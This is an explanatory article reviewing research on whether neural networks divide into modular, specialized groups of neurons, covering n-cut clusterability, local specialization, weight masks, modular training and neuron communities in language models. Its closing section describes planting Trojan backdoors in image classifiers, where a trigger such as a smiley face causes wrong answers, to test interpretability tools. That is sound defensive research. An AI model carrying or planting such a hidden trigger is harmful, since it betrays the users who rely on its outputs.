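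Shah had asked whether training on random labels would make a network less modular. These experiments suggest that the answer depends on whether the network can fit the labels. Clusterability, like the frivolous units in the Boston group's networks, can appear even when a network has learned nothing that applies to new images. Finding groups in a network is therefore no evidence that the network has broken its task into sensible parts.

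### Do some tasks produce clearer groups?

At first, Filan and colleagues suspected that networks form groups because different regions handle different types of input. To test this, they mixed the handwritten digits with a second dataset, where the task is to count vertical white lines on a black background. If they were right, a network trained on the mixture should have a lower n-cut than a network trained on either dataset alone.

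Without dropout, the n-cut was 8.88 for networks trained on digits and 7.36 for those trained on lines. Networks trained on mixtures fell in between, at 7.96 when both datasets supplied examples of every label and 8.26 when lines supplied labels 0 to 4 and digits supplied 5 to 9. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because counting lines is such an artificial task. With dropout, networks trained on lines got only 30% of new examples right.

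The researchers also proposed that groups of neurons form when a network can work on several parts of an input in parallel. To test this, they squeezed two digits side by side into one image and labeled it with the last digit of their sum, so 7 and 8 would give 5. A network could classify each digit separately and then combine the results. In the control images, both digits were the same and the label was that digit.

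The pruned networks trained to add had n-cuts further below those of their shuffled copies (8.46 against 9.18) than the controls did (8.92 against 9.04). With pictures of clothing, the margins were similar, at 0.41 for the adding networks and 0.35 for the controls, and the adding networks had slightly higher n-cuts than the controls. A similar experiment with small convolutional networks gave a modest difference in the expected direction, but after pruning, no network in either condition had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies.

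Zach wrote in his newsletter summary that the paired images increased modularity. One author pointed out in reply that the MLPs had become more clusterable only in the relative sense, and that the convolutional networks had become only somewhat more clusterable.

A task with many shared steps gave clearer results. Filan and colleagues trained MLPs to compute 512 polynomials in x and y at once. Each polynomial is a sum of some of the same nine terms, such as x² or xy², so a network could compute each term once and reuse it. After pruning, networks without regularization had an average n-cut of 8.01, compared with 9.30 for their shuffled copies. Even the pruned networks with L1 regularization passed the shuffle test. These results fit the idea of parallel work, but Filan and colleagues didn't run a control task whose outputs were equally complex but shared no terms, so something else about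 the task could be responsible.

In his dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) called these experiments' results on datasets ambiguous and wrote that no simple theory predicts them.

### Training networks to divide more cleanly

Filan and colleagues also tried to make networks more clusterable. One method added a penalty on the graph's second, third and fourth eigenvalues to the training objective, because a network can divide more cleanly when the first few eigenvalues are smaller.

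Training could lower this penalty just by changing the scale of the weights, without changing what the network does. For example, doubling a neuron's bias and the weights into it, then halving the weights out of it, changes the graph but not the network's output. To prevent this, the group rescaled the weights after every training step so that the weights and bias feeding each neuron kept a fixed overall size. They described this correction only for networks trained with the penalty, so the other n-cuts may partly reflect differences in scale that don't affect what a network computes.

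The researchers tested the penalty only on small MLPs with three layers of 64 neurons, using digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, because computing eigenvalues was slow. This was largely due to a coding problem that they noticed only when the paper was nearly ready. With pruning, the penalty lowered the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, and the number of networks with a lower n-cut than all their shuffled copies rose from four in ten to seven in ten.

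Accuracy on new images fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. The paper describes this loss as small, but the error rate rose by more than half. Without pruning, accuracy didn't fall, and the n-cut dropped from 10.02 to 8.93. But the n-cut of the shuffled copies dropped further, to 8.14, so relative clusterability got worse. The penalty had apparently changed the sizes of the weights more than their arrangement. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025) later introduced a different penalty, called "clusterability loss", to discourage interference between groups during training.

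The second method changes only the starting weights. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random. For MLPs, they multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. About nine in ten connections join neurons with different tags, so the average size of the weights stays the same (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 1).

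This worked much better. For pruned MLPs trained on digits, the average n-cut fell from 8.88 to 5.75, while the average for shuffled copies stayed at 9.20. The share of connection weight leaving a group fell from 74% to 48%, and accuracy on new images was 98.3% instead of 98.4%. Results for clothing images were similar.

In convolutional networks, changing the starting weights had little effect. Small networks scored better than all their shuffled copies before pruning, but only by about 1%, and none did after pruning. The VGGs failed this comparison both before and after pruning. The group used a gentler setting here, multiplying weights between different tags by 0.8, so a stronger one might have had more effect. They reported no test of the eigenvalue penalty in a convolutional network.

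The success in MLPs shows that a network can learn to classify digits while keeping much of an imposed grouping. But Filan and colleagues assigned the tags before training, so the groups need not match natural parts of the task.

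## Do the groups do separate jobs that a person could understand?

Some groups probably do separate jobs that a person could understand, but the typical group may not. Hod and colleagues found that more groups were unusually important to a network's accuracy than chance would produce, and that the neurons in a group tended to respond to the same image. But the groups rarely specialized in particular classes, and the method can't show what any group does.

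The pattern of connections alone doesn't show whether the groups do separate jobs that a person could understand. A group with few outside connections may still do several unrelated jobs or share a job with other groups. Even the networks that memorized noise formed groups.

### What a specialized group should look like

Hod and colleagues called a network *locally specialized* to the extent that particular groups of neurons carry out sub-tasks that a person could understand. Having people judge every group would take too long, so the researchers looked for signs that a computer could measure. They imagined an ideal network in which each group carries out a single sub-task that no other group does, and the overall task requires every sub-task.

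In such a network, removing a group would reduce accuracy, because no other group could do its job. Hod and colleagues called this *importance*. The neurons in a group would also respond to the same features or serve the same classes, which the researchers called *coherence*. But a group can have either property without being specialized. For example, removing a group that does five different jobs would also reduce accuracy.

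One example comes from networks trained to add two digits placed side by side in an image. Almost every group in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image, and random groups showed this pattern much less. However, this task has two obvious parts, unlike most tasks.

### Comparing each group with random ones

Hod and colleagues formed the groups using spectral clustering, as in the earlier clusterability study. They applied it to two kinds of graph, one linking neurons by their weights and the other by how strongly their activity was correlated, positively or negatively, across a set of images. They clustered each kind of graph both across the whole network and layer by layer. They used 16 groups for most networks and 32 for those trained on ImageNet.

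Layers at different depths tend to represent different things, so the researchers split every group by layer. They compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Without this control, a group might seem important just because it is large or because its layer is fragile.

They used four measures:

| Measure | What it is | Sign of specialization |
| --- | --- | --- |
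| Accuracy drop | Accuracy lost when the group is removed | High (importance) |
| Class range | The largest drop for any class minus the smallest | High (coherence) |
| Visualization score | The group's total response to an image optimized to excite it | High (coherence) |
| Output entropy | How evenly the network spreads its prediction across the classes when given that image | Low (coherence) |

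For example, if removing a group lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on cats, 2 on trucks and something in between on every other class, the class range is 28. A high visualization score means a single image can excite the whole group, so its neurons probably detect related features. If the network also confidently assigns that image to one class, the group may help the network recognize that class.

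### Two ways to add up the results

Hod and colleagues turned each comparison into a percentile, from 0.025 for a group that ranks ahead of all 19 random groups to 0.975 for one that ranks behind all of them. The *Fisher statistic* is the average of −ln(percentile) over all the groups, and chance alone would give about 0.98.

Low percentiles affect the Fisher statistic much more than high ones. Suppose three groups have percentiles of 0.025, 0.525 and 0.975. They contribute 3.69, 0.64 and 0.03, so the Fisher statistic is about 1.45, above 0.98. Only one group is unusual in the desired direction, and another is just as unusual in the opposite direction. A high Fisher statistic suggests that some groups stand out, but most groups could still be ordinary.

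The *effect measure* is meant to describe the typical group. It is the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is a group's result and μ is the average result of its random counterparts. For example, a group scores 1.5 if its result is a 3-point drop in accuracy and the average drop for random groups is 1 point, and it scores 0 if accuracy doesn't drop. For every measure except entropy, Hod and colleagues interpreted an average above 1 as a sign of specialization.

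A value below 1 is harder to interpret, because the formula limits how much a very large result can add. Suppose the damage is 2 points for half of all random groups and 0 for the other half, so that μ = 1. Those groups score 1.33 and 0, which gives an effect measure of 0.67 even though they are no different from random groups. An uneven spread of damage can therefore lower the effect measure by itself.

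### Important groups, but not for particular classes

The table shows results of clustering by weights across the whole network. Hod and colleagues reported no removal results for VGG-19 and no visualization results for ResNet18.

| Network | Accuracy drop: Fisher | Accuracy drop: effect | Visualization score: Fisher | Visualization score: effect | Class range: Fisher | Output entropy: Fisher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
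| MLP on MNIST | 2.13 | 1.123 | 1.32 | 1.003 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Small convolutional network on MNIST | 1.29 | 0.837 | 1.10 | 0.998 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.682 | 1.46 | 0.871 | 2.12 | 0.99 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.205 | 1.72 | 1.043 | 0.49 | 1.19 |
| VGG-19 on ImageNet | – | – | 1.91 | 1.061 | – | 1.03 |
| ResNet18 on ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.926 | – | – | 1.13 | – |

In these main experiments, the Fisher statistic for importance was above 0.98 for all five kinds of network from which they removed groups, however they formed the groups. VGG-16 had the best result, and its typical group was important too. Removing a group that scored 1.205 would reduce accuracy about 1.5 times as much as removing the average random group.

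The CIFAR-10 networks also had unusually important groups, but their effect measure was only 0.682. Removing a group with that score would lower accuracy about half as much as removing the average random group. The formula may account for some of this shortfall, but the score is still no evidence that the typical group was important.

The evidence for coherence depends on the measure. Visualization scores were usually higher than chance would predict, but often only slightly. VGG-16's effect measure of 1.043 corresponds to a response about 9% stronger than a random group's. The two class measures almost never showed significant coherence. The main exception in the table is the class range in the CIFAR-10 networks, where the effect measure was low, at 0.407.

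In VGG-16, removing a group did more damage than removing a random one but spread the damage more evenly across the classes. This would happen if the groups detected general features, such as edges or textures, that the network needs for many classes. Hod and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

They found no clear overall difference between clustering by weights and clustering by activity. This is encouraging, because clustering by weights doesn't require data. But in the CIFAR-10 networks, clustering by activity gave much higher Fisher statistics for the visualization score (2.34 and 2.67, against 1.46 and 1.00 for weights). That comparison is somewhat circular, since neurons with correlated activity are likely to respond to the same optimized image. The weight-based results are therefore better evidence of coherence, even though they are weaker.

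Hod and colleagues acknowledged that importance and coherence are stand-ins for what they wanted to know, and that a group with both properties might still not help anyone understand the network. They also noted that their method doesn't identify a group's sub-task or show how groups work together. They recommended using it to screen for groups that deserve a closer look.

### Could the groups just be copies?

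The redundant units that the Boston group studied could be a less interesting explanation. If clustering puts several near-copies of a neuron in one group, removing that group removes all of them, while removing a random group would usually leave some in place. The clustered group would then seem important and coherent even if it didn't carry out a distinct sub-task.

Hod and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that copies explain everything. First, clustering by activity should be better at finding copies, but it didn't reliably produce more important or coherent groups. Second, they trained CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or L2 regularization, which should leave fewer copies, and reported that many results improved. But the paper prints the same figures for these networks in both the removal and the visualization experiments. At least one set must be wrong, so the second argument is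 hard to assess.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, analyzed 249 small networks trained on handwritten digits. They expected dropout to make the networks less modular by spreading each function over many neurons, but it increased their modularity score more than L1 or L2 regularization did, because it made neurons within a group behave like near-copies of each other. They suggested that this might also explain why dropout made the networks of Filan and colleagues more clusterable. If so, some of the clearest groups in those networks may consist largely of near-copies.

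### What makes two neurons part of the same job?

Lange and colleagues also showed that the answer depends on how researchers define a job. Suppose two neurons both respond to a closed loop in a handwritten digit, but one affects only the score for 6 and the other only the score for 9. They belong in the same group if a neuron's job is defined by what activates it, but in different groups if its job is defined by what it affects.

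The researchers grouped each layer's neurons using eight measures of similarity, four of each of two kinds. Measures of the same kind usually agreed about which neurons belonged together, but measures of different kinds agreed little. Training reduced the disagreement only slightly. The networks were small and the task was simple, so larger networks might behave differently.

The visualization score depends on what activates a group, while the class measures depend on how the group affects the output. A group could easily be coherent by one standard and not by the other, which may help explain the mixed results for coherence.

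Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, raised a more basic objection to grouping neurons. They argued that the weights do the computing and that neurons can be "wires" that only carry information, so two jobs can share neurons while using different weights. They also pointed out that modules defined by connections or activity, as in the Berkeley group's 2020 paper, might not correspond to functions.

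Csordás and colleagues started from a function instead. They froze a trained network's weights and chose a sub-task, such as addition in a network that could both add and multiply. They then trained a *mask*, a list of which weights to keep and which to set to zero, with a penalty for keeping weights the sub-task didn't need. The surviving weights are the part of the network that can do the sub-task.

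The networks used partly separate weights for addition and multiplication, with more sharing near the input and output than in the middle. But when a network had to add two separate pairs of numbers, it learned addition twice, whereas a programmer would write one addition routine and use it for both pairs. In one kind of network, removing the weights needed for the first pair reduced accuracy on that pair from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on the second pair stayed at 94%. On a language task, the networks also learned special weights for particular combinations of commands, although the same rules covered all of them.

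In image classifiers, Csordás and colleagues found sets of weights that were each responsible for a single class. Hod and colleagues found almost no groups of neurons that were. Both results can be right, because weights used for only one class may connect neurons that are used for many classes.

One weakness of masks is that researchers have to guess a function before they can look for it, which clustering doesn't require. Another weakness is that training a mask may create a part that the network never used as a unit. Wortsman and colleagues (2020) found subnetworks that performed well on given tasks inside a network with random weights. Csordás and colleagues partly addressed this second problem by removing the weights they had found and checking which abilities the network lost.

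### Does separating the groups make them specialize?

If ordinary training doesn't produce clearly separate parts, researchers can try to train networks that have them. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) first confirmed that ordinary networks are hard to divide. They measured the share of a layer's squared weights that fell within groups. With two groups, the share was 0.6 in a network trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.5 for a random division.

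The researchers then assigned neurons to groups arbitrarily and rewarded the network during training for keeping its weights inside those groups. One small network learned to add with no weights between groups. On CIFAR-10, they used automated pruning to find the circuit for each label, meaning the connections the network needs to recognize it. The circuits in an ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than those in the network trained for separation. Smaller circuits leave less for a person to examine, but this result isn't surprising, since the training discouraged most of the possible connections.

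Two versions of the paper reach different conclusions about specialization. *Modular Training* reports that groups specialized in particular labels, including one group that was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing deer. *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* concludes that the separated networks were no more specialized than ordinary ones. The second conclusion is more informative, because a group that recognizes deer is evidence for the training method only if ordinary networks lack such groups. Keeping groups apart seems to make circuits smaller without giving each group a job that a person would recognize.

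Discussing the Berkeley results in his 2024 dissertation, Filan wrote that modularity needs some functional relevance to be useful for understanding networks, and that clustering does find important and coherent groups, "although not all groups of neurons found are so". His final case study examined networks that predict rewards in a video game, using more standard tools that look for the features a network represents. Those tools showed that the networks failed in unfamiliar situations, but gave no clear picture of what the networks were computing.

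### Groups in language models

More recent studies have found stronger signs of specialization in language models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) identified the neurons that models use for 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, social reasoning or physical reasoning. These neurons overlapped for tasks that rely on the same brain network in humans and were distinct for tasks that rely on different networks. Like Csordás and colleagues, Han's team began with known tasks. Similar tasks may also use similar wording, which could account for some of the overlap.

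*Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divides neurons into 10, 15 or 20 modules without starting from a list of tasks. A language model then labels each module by summarizing text that strongly activates it. With 10 modules, one covered programming in general. With 20, it split into more specific modules, such as analyzing and debugging code. Every module had a label that made sense to people. But the labels describe what activates a module, which may differ from how the module affects the output, as Lange and colleagues found in small networks.

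The most direct test so far is *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026). It describes a search, with no behaviors chosen in advance, for small groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. The search found thousands of groups, for jobs such as grammatical agreement, completing fixed phrases, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3% of new prompts, groups of at most 128 neurons passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer. This is much better evidence of separate jobs than importance or coherence. But no group this small passed on the other 90% or so of prompts, so the result doesn't show that the whole model divides into understandable parts.

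### Casper's later standard

By 2023, Casper wanted interpretability research to be useful to engineers. In his podcast interview with Filan, he said it should help people find and fix faults in AI systems, especially dangerous behavior that ordinary testing would miss. He thought most interpretability work in AI safety aimed at basic understanding, and that more of it should aim at practical use. Basic research can be valuable, he said, but it is hard to know whether it was useful until somebody applies it. Powerful AI might also arrive soon, leaving little time for indirect approaches.

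He and his colleagues had therefore tested interpretability tools on faults they planted, called Trojans. They trained image classifiers to give a wrong answer whenever a picture contained a trigger, such as a cartoon smiley face, and checked whether the tools helped to identify it. Methods that generate revealing images, which Hod and colleagues had used to measure coherence, ranged from useless to successful almost half the time. These tests had a known right answer, which the local specialization study lacked because nobody knew the true sub-tasks of its groups. Hod, Casper and their coauthors had described that study's connection to finding faults as indirect.

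Casper remained interested in modularity and in removing unneeded parts from networks. He coauthored *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works that connects interpretability with modularity and network compression, among other fields. He has also written that frivolous units can be seen as useless modules, which a network could reuse to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Removing them instead would leave simpler circuits to interpret.

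In the interview, he was more enthusiastic about designing networks to be understandable than about analyzing them only after training. He suggested combining several methods in one network, including sparse connections, built-in modularity and training on inputs designed to fool it. He expected this to reduce performance somewhat, but thought researchers had hardly begun to look for combinations that would keep the reduction small.
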